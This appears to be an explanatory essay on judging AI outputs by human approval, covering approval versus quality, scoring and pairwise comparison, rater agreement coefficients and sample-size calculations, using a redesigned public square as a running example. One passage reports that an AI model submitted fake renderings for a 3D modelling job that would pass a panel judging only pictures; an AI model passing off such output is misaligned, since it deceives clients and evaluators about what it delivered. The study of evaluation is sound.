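# Evaluating AI Outputs by Human Judgement When No Independent Metric Exists

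## What does it mean to test an AI system when human approval is the only standard?

Human evaluation measures an AI system by asking people to judge its outputs. Developers rely on it for essays, images, plans, advice and designs, where no calculation gives the right answer. Other outputs don't need human judgement, and mathematical proofs are the clearest example. An AI system can write a proof in the language of Lean, a program that accepts a formal argument only if every step follows from the rules. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem holds, even if no mathematician finds the argument elegant or readable.

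Suppose a city asks an AI system to redesign a public square. The system returns drawings of paths, benches, a row of trees, and a canopy over the market stalls. A surveyor can check the slope of a ramp, and an engineer can calculate the load on the canopy. But no instrument can measure whether this is a good square, so the city has to show people the drawings and ask them.

Lean provides an independent metric, a way of scoring an output that does not depend on anyone's opinion of it. The square has no such metric, but much computer code does. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen gives the example of a function that should return the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If it does not return 5 for 15 and 20, it is wrong. Huyen advises using this kind of check wherever one exists. Evaluation becomes harder for tasks like writing a good essay, where somebody first has to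 say what "good" means. The square poses the same problem, with the added difficulty that the city will have to live with it.

### Quality, approval and the approval model

It is easy to run three quantities together here. Quality, written Q, is how good an output is by the standard the city cares about, whether or not anyone can observe it. Approval, A, is what a human rater answers: a score, a choice, a yes or a no. An approval model is a program that developers train on past ratings so that it predicts A for outputs nobody has rated yet. Call its prediction Â. If all three use the same scale, the errors add up:

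Q − Â = (Q − A) + (A − Â)

The last bracket is prediction error, which a developer can reduce with more ratings and better training. Neither changes Q − A, because an approval model that predicted every rating perfectly would still reproduce every mistake the raters make.

The rating usually happens in a sandbox, a closed test setting in which people inspect outputs but nobody acts on them. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) sketched an engineering system along these lines, which would discuss requirements with its users, generate candidate designs, test them in simulation, present and explain the results, and repeat the process as often as necessary. Nothing is built during this process, so people who rate the square in such a setting are judging a drawing of a place they have never sat in.

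Two projects in Montréal come close to the imaginary case. In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, Mushkani (2026) describes how residents judged photographs and AI-generated images of public space. In the photographic project, Street Review, twelve people rated 120 street images for accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity, and a model learned to predict their scores. On images held back from training, its predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.89). A − Â is therefore small, though only for a small set of streets in a single city. The result doesn't measure Q − A. Mushkani points out that street photographs don't reliably show harassment, policing or the cultural markers that make people feel they belong. Neither the model nor a rater who doesn't know the street has access to this information.

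Approval can also exceed quality because the system has produced something that only looks right. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects, including architecture and product design, and asked human evaluators to judge the results. When the organisers tested newer models in mid-2026, one evaluation found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had submitted fake renderings for a 3D modelling job, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report. The only way to find out was to open the model file and inspect the geometry. A panel that looked only at the pictures, as the residents do with the square, would have had no reason to object.

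In the same round, the organisers calibrated an automated judge of human approval on the work of older models, then used it to grade the new ones. 新智元 reports that it overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, though it put the models in roughly the right order. A city could have used this judge to choose between two systems, but not to decide whether either was good enough.

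General-purpose chatbots can serve as approval models without special training, but the results are uneven. *Assessing Greenspace Attractiveness with ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (Malekzadeh, Biernacka and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' ratings of street-level photographs with the answers of residents of Łódź, Poland. The models and residents agreed well on attractive parks and on unattractive meadows and waste ground, but poorly on the rest. A crude rule that rates parks as attractive and waste ground as unattractive would produce much the same pattern, so the good agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

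Developers also use approval models to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank a system's outputs, developers fit an approval model (here called a reward model) to the rankings, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that it more often produces outputs the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains on people's choices without a separate reward model.

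### Four ways of asking

The simplest way to measure A is to ask for a score. The Street Review raters used a scale from 1 to 4. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on the Montréal work, describes some sessions in which twelve participants in three groups scored 20 images alone, discussed them with a moderator, and then agreed on group scores for the same images. The group scores were not averages of the individual ones. Mushkani found that discussion led people to reinterpret a criterion, notice something else in the picture, or revise their initial scores. Scores therefore depend on the procedure, so readers need to know whether residents discussed a square before giving it a 3.

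Another weakness of scores is that one person's 3 may be another person's 2. Pairwise comparison avoids this because raters only choose the better of two outputs. Huyen observes that most people can't put a number on a song but can say which of two songs they like more. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, used this method with experts from the relevant occupations, who ranked unlabelled pieces of work and spent over an hour on the average comparison. Even without labels, the text could still reveal which model had written it, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

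Comparing two outputs can show which is better, but not whether either is good. Mazeika and colleagues addressed this by rating AI agents on the same scale as human professionals. They used Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, and fixed the professionals' rating at 1,000.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count answers that express no preference. For the second Montréal project, *LIVS* (2025), residents compared AI-generated images of public spaces on criteria such as safety and comfort, with a neutral option always available. Mushkani used their choices to tune an image generator by DPO, then invited 25 residents to compare its pictures with those of the untuned version. Of 2,100 comparisons, the tuned version won 700, the untuned version won 300, and 1,100 were neutral. The tuned version's share can correctly be reported as 33%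 of all comparisons, 70% if neutral answers are dropped, or just under 60% if they are split evenly. Neutral answers were more common where the images looked alike, the prompt was vague, or the criterion depended on something outside the picture, so dropping them hides the finding that raters often had no basis for choosing. The tuning itself excluded neutral answers, because DPO needs a preferred image and a rejected one.

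With a rubric, the city lists what a good square needs (a step-free route, shade at noon, seating for forty), and raters tick off each item instead of judging whether the square is good overall. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used rubrics for tasks its own staff do, including graphic design. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models scored 65% on the rubric on average. Rubrics are good for locating faults, but they cover only what somebody thought to write down. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each project but abandoned them because a design could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards, as a square would if all forty seats faced a blank wall.

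One benchmark asks evaluators to accept or reject the AI's work. The evaluator reads the brief, compares the AI's work with a human professional's, and decides whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the job they commissioned. Evaluators can also rate acceptable work as better than the professional's. This form of judgement comes closest to the decision a real client has to make, and it is hard to pass. When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent's work was accepted on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 in the mid-2026 round.

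The scores of 65% on a rubric and 15.8% on accept-or-reject do not conflict about how good AI systems are. They come from different tasks and models, and the two forms of test would give different scores even on identical work, since a client usually sends back a design that meets two-thirds of its requirements. Epoch's own follow-up illustrates this with a single set of tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

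### What the approval is for

If 20 of 25 residents accept the drawings of the square, the conclusions the city can draw depend on how it wants to use their approval.

Approval may be the standard itself. If the city wants a square that residents find beautiful, neither the 20 who said yes nor the five who said no can be wrong, because there is no further fact to be wrong about. Q is then the approval of everyone whose taste counts. The city still has to worry about whether the 25 people resemble the rest of the town, and whether they will feel the same about the square as they did about the picture.

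Or approval may be evidence of a hidden fact. Will the canopy stand up? It will or it won't, and residents don't make it sounder by liking it. The weight of an approval then depends on a ratio:

P(approve | sound) / P(approve | unsound)

If residents approve 80% of sound canopies and 80% of unsound ones, the ratio of those rates is 1, and neither 20 approvals nor 2,000 would change the odds that a canopy is sound. If an engineer who has checked the calculations approves 95% of sound canopies and 10% of unsound ones, the ratio is 9.5, and her approval would raise even odds to 9.5 to 1, or a probability of about 90%. These numbers are invented, but in general, when a panel judges a question of fact, who the raters are and what they have been able to inspect can matter far more than how many there are. Huyen gives the example of whether mobile phone radiation causes brain tumours, which should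 not be settled by showing users a "yes" and a "no" and asking which they prefer.

Finally, approval may be a forecast. The city wants people to use the square, and it takes the 20 acceptances as a sign that they will. This is also a factual claim, which anyone can check later by counting the people in the square. Residents may sincerely like the design and never go there, because they live across town or because the bus stop is on the other side of the road. Sandbox tests are poorly suited to catching this. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that evaluators would have to wait to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. That rule is sensible for a benchmark that has to produce a score, but it removes the projects that would test whether approval predicts results.

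Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a related distinction between the roles of RLHF raters, which helps show whose approval is the standard. Raters may extend the designers' judgement. The city's chief architect has no time to look at 5,000 images, so she hires people to judge as she would, and she can overrule them where they differ from her. Alternatively, raters may have authority of their own as a representative sample of the public, a sort of "mini-legislature". Then the architect should not overrule them, and it would be even worse to drop the ones who disagree with her. Coyne's remaining category, evidence, covers questions of fact and of what a community thinks, where the panel works like an opinion poll. Forecasts would also fall under evidence, but they deserve separate treatment because they can later be checked against what happened.

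Developers have made different choices here, not always openly. Coyne quotes the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained model, as saying that they were aligning it to their own preferences. He notes that they screened raters partly on how often the raters agreed with them. An Anthropic team working at about the same time let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them on agreement. Both teams collected rankings of chatbot answers, but OpenAI's rankings are evidence of what its researchers wanted, while Anthropic's are, at best, evidence of what was in fact helpful or harmless.

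The choice of role also determines how to interpret disagreement among raters. If they disagree about the canopy, at least one of them is wrong, but disagreement about its colour may itself be the finding. Coyne argues that it is a mistake to demand high agreement in the second case.

The practical danger is a question that doesn't make clear which role is meant. Ask 25 residents "Is this a good design?" and one will report whether she likes it, another will guess whether the canopy would survive a storm, and a third will try to imagine whether his neighbours would come. Averaging those answers gives a number that measures nothing in particular. Coyne calls this fragmentation, and suspects that it explains some of the low agreement that RLHF studies report. Coyne proposes splitting the task into separate questions, each with its own raters, wording and checks. For the square, engineers would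 check the canopy with calculations, a representative panel would judge how the place looks, and someone would later count visitors to check the forecast. This costs more, and it does not tell the city how to weigh a handsome square against a busy one. A single overall rating doesn't resolve that either, because it combines the two without showing how much each counted.

### Approval as a design principle

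The idea of building AI systems around approval is older than its use in chatbots. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. At the time, advanced AI systems were usually pictured as goal-directed, meaning that they would be given a measure of how good outcomes are and would pick whatever action leads to the best one. Christiano's agent scores actions instead. In *Abstract approval-direction*, it picks the action a that maximises V(a), the extent to which its human operator would consider that action good "upon reflection".

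A goal-directed system built to maximise visitors to the square might recommend closing the park next door. An approval-directed system would not, because the planner in charge would rate that proposal badly. But it would also pass over a design that was better than the planner could recognise, even after thinking it over. Christiano accepted that limit, and in return he expected mistakes to be mild. A planner who rates carelessly should get mediocre proposals rather than a system that works against her.

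Because the definition says "upon reflection", V is the rating that the operator would give after considering the action at length, which Christiano imagined as a few hours' thought. Evaluators instead collect A, which a crowdworker with a queue of images gives much more quickly. If reflection improves judgement, V is closer to Q than A is. But nobody observes V, so a system has to infer it from the ratings that people actually gave. Christiano went on to build a research programme on the hope that approval-directed agents were possible. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 post that revisits the programme, says the attraction is that such an agent would not lie to its supervisors, because they would not want it to, but adds that this sounds much simpler than it is.

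Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggested that machine learning could be used to predict human approval from what people have already written and filmed. News, fiction, court records, advice columns and moral philosophy contain many examples of people reacting to what others do. Members of the public could then try to fool the resulting model with odd cases, and developers could train it on its mistakes. The model would supply common-sense defaults, rule out plans that almost anyone would object to, and give an approval-directed agent a starting point when its operator had not yet expressed a view. Drexler did not intend it to replace asking people, who would still be consulted when the model predicted that they would care about something but could not predict whether they would approve.

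Drexler attached a warning, twice, that bears on every test in which people judge a plan. Predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event. Write e for the possible results of building design d. The approval a city should expect once the square exists is

Σ P(e | d) × A(e)

where the sum runs over all the results. An approval model of Drexler's kind supplies A(e). It says nothing about P(e | d).

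Suppose a square could turn out either sheltered and busy, which 90% of residents would approve of, or windswept and empty, which 10% would. If the canopy funnels the wind and makes the bad result 70% likely, expected approval is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. But the drawings show people drinking coffee in the sun. If residents looking at them put the chance of the bad result at 10%, they arrive at 0.82. The whole gap comes from misjudging the wind, not from residents being wrong about what they like, so a model that predicted their tastes perfectly would not close it.

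An approval model can still catch a bad plan if the plan shows its results. If the drawings show every tree in the square felled to make room for the canopy, nobody needs a forecast to see that. Drexler expected approval models to be effective at judging the consequences that a plan intends and predicts.

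## How consistent are human ratings?

Reliability is how far ratings repeat across raters or occasions. A different 25 residents might have scored the drawings of the square differently, and the same 25 might score them differently next month. If reliability is low, a gap between two designs' scores may reflect only who was on the panel.

### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose an AI system produces 200 designs, two planners accept or reject each one, and they agree on 142, or 71%. Whether 71% is good depends on how often the planners would have agreed without looking at the designs.

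Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater accepts. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If each planner accepts half of the designs, Pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ is 0.21 / 0.5 = 0.42. If each accepts 80%, Pₑ rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ is 0.03 / 0.32, or about 0.09.

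| | Each accepts half | Each accepts 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 71 | 131 |
| Both reject | 71 | 11 |
| They disagree | 58 | 58 |
| Agreement | 71% | 71% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.42 | 0.09 |

The drop reflects real disagreement about which designs to reject. In the right-hand column, each planner rejects 40 designs, but they both reject only 11 of the same ones. When the first planner rejects a design, the second also rejects it 27.5% of the time, hardly more than the second's 20% rejection rate across all designs. The planners agree on 71% of designs, but if the city hired them to weed out bad ones, it has learned almost nothing.

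Two pairs of raters can agree at nearly the same rate but have different kappas. For *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), a project on searching engineering drawings, three people graded how relevant the search results were. One pair agreed on 76.7% of results, with a kappa of 0.51, while another agreed on 77.2%, with a kappa of only 0.36.

Some statisticians think kappa is too low when one answer is rare. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) paid 46 people with relevant degrees to grade search results. The graders said a document fully resolved the searcher's need 11.8% of the time. Their kappa on this question was 0.41, although their raw agreement works out to about 88%. AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.85. For the two planners who each accept 80% of designs, AC1 would be 0.57, compared with a kappa of 0.09.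 AC1 stays closer to the planners' raw agreement. Kappa depends more on whether they reject the same designs, so it gives a more useful warning for a panel that has to catch the occasional bad one.

### Coefficients for panels and scores

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who sort the same items into categories. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a scale. Real panels are often messier, because people skip items or see only some of them. Krippendorff's alpha copes with that, and with any number of raters:

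α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same design, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings. For yes-or-no answers, a disagreement counts as 1. For scores it is usually the squared difference, so a 3 against a 4 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. If the average squared difference is 1.2 for scores of the same design and 2 for scores drawn at random, alpha is 1 − 1.2/2 = 0.4.

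*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters sort every item into categories. This is nearly right. Alpha for the two planners would be 0.42 and 0.10. The coefficients differ noticeably when one rater is much more lenient than the other, because kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category, while alpha pools the two raters' ratings.

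The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the designs:

ICC = V(designs) / [V(designs) + V(raters) + V(error)]

V(raters) is the variation caused by some raters being more generous than others. Some versions of the ICC leave it out. Suppose one planner gives three designs 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The planners rank the designs identically and differ by exactly one point on each, so the ICC for consistency is 1, while the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67. A city that only wants the best design can use the consistency version. If it has a pass mark of 4, it needs the absolute agreement version, because the planners disagree about whether the middle design passes.

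All of these coefficients depend on the designs as well as the raters. If the 200 designs are about equally good, V(designs) is close to zero, and so is the ICC, however careful the raters are. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), two AI raters scored messages from online discussions. On some criteria they usually agreed exactly, but the ICC was low because most messages got the same score. A panel that looks unreliable on a shortlist of strong designs might still rate the full set reliably.

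No single reliability threshold suits every task. James points out that researchers disagree about the usual labels for reliability scores, such as "moderate" and "substantial", and that scores from different coefficients are not always comparable.

### Three expert panels

In GDPval, experts compared unlabelled work and spent over an hour on each comparison, on average. These are about the best conditions for human evaluation, and pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time.

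Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the AI's work as 1, a preference for the professional's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. They measured agreement by subtracting the gap between two experts' scores from 1, so an expert who calls a tie half-agrees with one who picks a winner. This measure differs slightly from the planners' percentage agreement. Two people who chose among the three answers at random would score 56% on average.

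Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct for chance because they say kappa and alpha suit ordered scores less well, although alpha has a version for ordered scores. The correction could matter because one-sided results raise agreement even if nobody looks at the work. If a model loses 85% of its comparisons and never ties, experts who voted at random in that proportion would agree 74.5% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, which Patwardhan and colleagues explain by saying that weak work is easier to tell from a professional's and wins less often. Some of the 71% agreement may therefore be due to chance. Schmidt and colleagues used each person's grades to work out which of two search systems that person favoured, and found that pairs of graders agreed 72.1% of the time. The winners there were evenly split, and kappa was 0.42.

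Agreement was far lower in chemistry. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products*, Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that plans how to make complicated molecules. Ten chemists from groups that specialise in such syntheses rated 148 key steps from 1 to 5, without knowing which the AI had proposed and which came from published human work. They gave 1,040 ratings in all. Alpha was 0.24 for strategic value, 0.23 for feasibility, 0.17 for overall quality and 0.13 for elegance.

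The choice of items may partly explain the low agreement. Each item was a step that its route depended on, and Armstrong and colleagues used only molecules for which the AI's strategy matched the published one, so the steps probably differed less in quality than a wider selection would have. The chemists also used the scale differently, and alpha counts a rater's generosity as disagreement. Even so, agreement was low for specialists judging their own subject. Their disagreement about feasibility is the most troubling result, because a reaction either works as drawn or it doesn't, so differences of taste can't explain it.

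At the other extreme, experts agreed almost perfectly in *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks that involve blueprints, scans and charts. For 50 tasks, three experts marked each rubric item pass or fail without knowing which model had done the work. Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of the verdicts, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.996. The experts passed about 70% of the items, so the agreement wasn't high just because nearly every verdict was the same. The study covered only the more important items, and Singh and colleagues had removed some that the work passed easily, which if anything made agreement harder.

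### What the rater has to decide

Singh and colleagues say they expected near-unanimity, because their rubrics consist of factual checks, such as whether a computed value falls within a stated tolerance. The expert only has to find the number and compare it. A chemist who scores elegance has to decide what elegance is, how to weigh a clever ring closure against a clumsy protecting group, and what separates a 3 from a 4. Competent chemists can disagree on any of these even when they agree about the chemistry.

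Someone still has to make such decisions when writing a rubric, but only once, in advance. An expert spent three to eight hours on each MKA task, including writing the rubric, and a second expert reviewed it. The 99.8% agreement shows that three people apply one rubric in the same way, but not that they would have written the same rubric. If the city asks whether a design has at least 40 seats, its raters will agree almost perfectly, but they won't have decided whether 40 is the right number.

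These studies also differ in their raters and materials, so the comparison is loose. Better evidence comes from asking the same people several questions about the same items. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Three raters in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, agreed 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question but only 58% of the time on which reply was better. For one pair of raters, kappa on the second question was slightly below zero.

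*ReFigBench* (2026) found a similar result when people compared AI reconstructions of scientific figures. On 154 pairs that more than one person judged, they agreed 59% of the time. So comparing two outputs doesn't guarantee agreement, even though comparison is reputed to be the more reliable method.

### Comparing against scoring

Testing that reputation requires the same people to both rate and compare the same things. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* with 150 Chinese paintings and 15 specialists, five for each of three types of painting. The specialists scored each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same criteria, with ties allowed.

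Specialists agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Zhao and colleagues used Elo to turn each specialist's comparisons into a ranking, then measured how closely the specialists' rankings matched using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. But that test favours comparison, since each specialist compared a painting about 24 times on each criterion and scored it only once. A fairer test is to work out which painting in each pair a specialist's scores imply is better, then measure whether specialists agree more on these implied choices or on their direct ones. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.31 for scores and 0.37 for comparisons. All five specialists agreed on 29% of pairs when their choices came from scores and on 42% when they compared directly.

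Scoring works less well because specialists use the scale so differently. One specialist's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across specialists. Heavy use of 1s and 5s is probably the bigger problem here, because a specialist's overall generosity doesn't affect how they rank the paintings, but someone who gives almost everything a 1 or a 5 can't show which of two good paintings is better.

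A flaw in the study's design may make comparison look better than it is. The specialists always scored the paintings first, so they already knew them when they compared them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the break between the two tasks may not have removed this advantage.

Comparison also took much longer than scoring, filling about 108 of the specialists' 115 hours. One specialist's comparisons took about seven hours and gave a ranking that correlated 0.86 with the full comparison panel's. Three specialists' scores took less than an hour and a half in total and gave a ranking that correlated 0.91 with the full scoring panel's. Both correlations are somewhat inflated because each full panel includes the specialists being checked against it. The two panels' rankings also differ, so the correlations don't measure agreement with the same ranking. Still, a city with a fixed budget might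 do better to have more people score its designs than to have fewer people compare them.

Zhao and colleagues ended up using both comparisons and scores. They ranked the paintings using the comparisons, and used the paintings on which the specialists' scores agreed closely to define what a 2, 3 or 4 meant.

### What averaging buys

Hiring more raters helps because their individual errors partly cancel. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

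Rₖ = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Averaging scores from k raters doesn't change the real differences between designs, but it divides the variance of the raters' independent errors by k. Substituting this smaller error variance into the ICC gives the formula.

| Reliability of one rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (elegance of a synthesis step) | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
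| 0.24 (strategic value of a step) | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 0.57 (usefulness of a search result) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

For the search-result row, the formula's prediction of 0.80 is close to the measured value. Schmidt and colleagues found an alpha of 0.571 for single grades, which they considered too low to rely on, and 0.802 for the average of a panel, usually three people.

The chemists' ratings are harder to make reliable by averaging. Each step received about seven ratings, so the formula gives their average a reliability of about 0.69 for strategic value and 0.51 for elegance. Reaching 0.8 on elegance would have taken about 27 chemists per step. But Armstrong and colleagues were more interested in whether the AI's steps scored worse than the human ones as a group, and the precision of that comparison depends on the number of steps as well as the number of raters.

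Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. In the Montréal sessions described earlier, residents discussed images and then agreed on a group score. Discussion may well have improved their judgement, but four residents who have persuaded one another should not be counted as four independent raters in the formula. The same is true of residents who were all influenced by the same flattering sunset in the drawing. Their errors go in the same direction, so averaging does not remove them.

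### Asking the same person twice

Low agreement between two raters might mean that they want different things, or that each rater's own answers vary. To find out, evaluators show each rater some items twice. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs of paintings for each specialist, with at least ten other pairs in between. The specialists made the same choice between 78% and 93% of the time.

How often raters repeat their own choices sets a natural ceiling on how often they agree with each other. If a specialist repeats 78% of her choices, a second rater with exactly the same tastes and the same inconsistency would also agree with her only 78% of the time. If two real raters agree less often than they agree with themselves, the shortfall comes from lasting differences between them. If they agree 71% of the time, their disagreement would be mostly due to inconsistency if each repeated 75% of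 her choices, but mostly due to lasting differences if each repeated 95%.

Ten pairs is a short gap, though, and the specialists may have remembered some of their answers. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports a much longer gap, with one annotator rescoring a set of images after six months. Weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, and most scores that changed did so by a single point. After looking at the images whose scores had changed, the researchers concluded that the annotator had become more alert to errors in how people were represented, so they describe the change as refinement. That is plausible, but with one person and no outside standard, it is hard to tell better judgement from a shift in mood or strictness. For the city, this means that a 3 from last spring and a 3 from this autumn may not be equivalent, even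 from the same resident.

The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* also rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Their ratings were highly consistent with their own earlier ones, but they agreed poorly with one another about meaning, so carelessness can't be the main reason for their disagreement. They seem to have had settled but different ideas of what it takes for two texts to mean the same thing.

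### Why raters disagree

Averaging handles carelessness better than it handles the other causes of inconsistency. If residents occasionally click the wrong button or miss a staircase in the drawing, their slips are unrelated and mostly cancel. Evaluators can also detect carelessness directly. Schmidt and colleagues sometimes planted an obviously irrelevant document among the search results and threw out the review of anyone who gave it credit. Zhao and colleagues looked for circles, where someone prefers painting A to B, B to C, and C to A. Circles made up at most 4.5% of any specialist's possible triples, so the panel's disagreements were mostly not due to inattention.

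But carelessness can also be systematic. A tired rater may start giving everything a 3, or always choose the prettier picture. James cites research suggesting that tight deadlines push people towards such superficial judgements, which can raise agreement. If 25 hurried residents all use the same shortcut, their average will be very stable but no more accurate.

Averaging doesn't fix an ambiguous question. Suppose the city asks residents whether the square is accessible, and half take this to mean free of steps while the other half take it to mean close to a bus stop. A level square on the edge of town gets 5s from the first group and 1s from the second. As more residents respond, the average settles on 3, which measures neither step-free access nor closeness to a bus stop. If three-quarters of the residents had thought of steps, it would settle on 4. Coyne's remedy is to ask two separate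 questions. If agreement rises when the wording changes but the raters and designs stay the same, the original wording was the problem.

Differences of taste are harder to handle, because whether averaging helps depends on what the city wants to know. Suppose 60% of the town would give a red canopy a 5 and 40% would give it a 1. A small panel might by chance contain mostly people who like it, and a larger representative one will get closer to the true average of 3.4. If the city only needs the average, that is enough. But no resident thinks the canopy deserves 3.4, and a beige one that everybody finds tolerable could get the same score. James recommends publishing the spread of answers alongside the agreement coefficient, which would at least show the city whether residents are divided over a canopy or agree that it is tolerable.

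Lasting differences between raters often follow group lines, so comparing groups is one way to find them. In the chemistry study, raters from one of the three groups gave the published human steps higher marks for strategic value, while the other two groups showed no such preference. Two of the groups rated all 148 steps and the third rated a subset, so easier material didn't cause the difference. It may come from taste or training. *AttuneBench* offers a weaker example. The two raters who agreed least were a woman aged 18 to 24 with anxiety and a man aged 25 to 34 with no diagnosis, and the researchers remark on how different they were. But with only three raters, some pair had to agree least, and almost any two people differ in ways that could seem to explain it.

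Evaluators can always raise the coefficient by removing the people who disagree. The team that managed Schmidt's graders could exclude people for low agreement with the others, but did so only once, with almost no effect on the main result. This is a reasonable safeguard when a question has a right answer, such as whether a document contains a fact, and most graders get it right. On a matter of taste, such as the colour of the canopy, the panel would look more reliable only because the 40% who hate red had been dropped.

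## How many judgements does a comparison need?

Suppose two AI systems design public squares, and a city wants to know which system's designs residents prefer. It shows each of 25 residents two drawings, one from each system, and 14 residents (56%) prefer system B's. Tossing a fair coin 25 times would give a split at least that uneven 69% of the time, so the city has learned very little.

### The power calculation

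Let p be the share of all such comparisons that B would win. The preference margin is d = p − ½. In a sample of n independent judgements, B's share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is close to 1/(2√n) when p is near ½.

At 5% significance, the city declares a winner only if B's share is more than 1.96 standard errors from a half. Equally good systems would cross that line 5% of the time. The city also wants 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of declaring a winner if the margin really is d. For that, the true share has to lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond the line, because a sample falls more than 1.28 standard errors short of the truth 10% of the time. So

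d = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n)

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / 4d² ≈ 2.63 / d²

A 56% win rate is a margin of 0.06, which needs about 730 judgements.

| True win rate | Margin | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 730 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,600 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 26,300 |

With only 25 residents, B needs 18 wins to reach significance. If its true win rate is 56%, that happens about 8% of the time. When it does, the city sees a win rate of at least 72% and concludes that B is much better than it is.

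Neutral answers don't count towards n. In the Montréal image test described earlier, residents gave 1,100 neutral answers out of 2,100. At that rate, the city would need about 1,530 comparisons to get 730 decisive ones.

The formula needs a value for d before the study starts. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, suggests estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, and gives the example of a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50. But the 95% confidence interval for 28 wins out of 50 runs from about 42% to 70%. The city might need 66 judgements or a million, or the system that lost the pilot might be better. A pilot that small can identify a very large advantage, but when the systems are close it is safer to set d to the smallest advantage that would change the city's decision.

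### How small real margins are

Lee measured margins on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, six (17.6%) had a margin of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 500 votes to detect.

The other 28 pairs were easier to separate. Across all 34, the median margin was 0.32, which would take 26 votes to detect, so Lee's figures don't support the abstract's statement that most comparisons have small margins. Lee adds that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, which may make the sample look easier than a typical comparison. Developers often care about the hard cases, since a new version of a model is usually only a little better than the last.

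Margins of 0.10 or less also made up 14.2% of 5,016 comparisons between AI-generated images and 41% of 66 pairs of models on BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code that the models wrote. Both percentages are rough, because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten judgements. With ten judgements, two evenly matched systems will show a margin above 0.10 about 34% of the time, and a system with a true win rate of 70% will show a margin of 0.10 or less just as often.

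### Spending judgements cleverly

Choosing more carefully which drawings to show won't save the city money when the difference between the two systems is spread over many kinds of prompt, as Lee proves.

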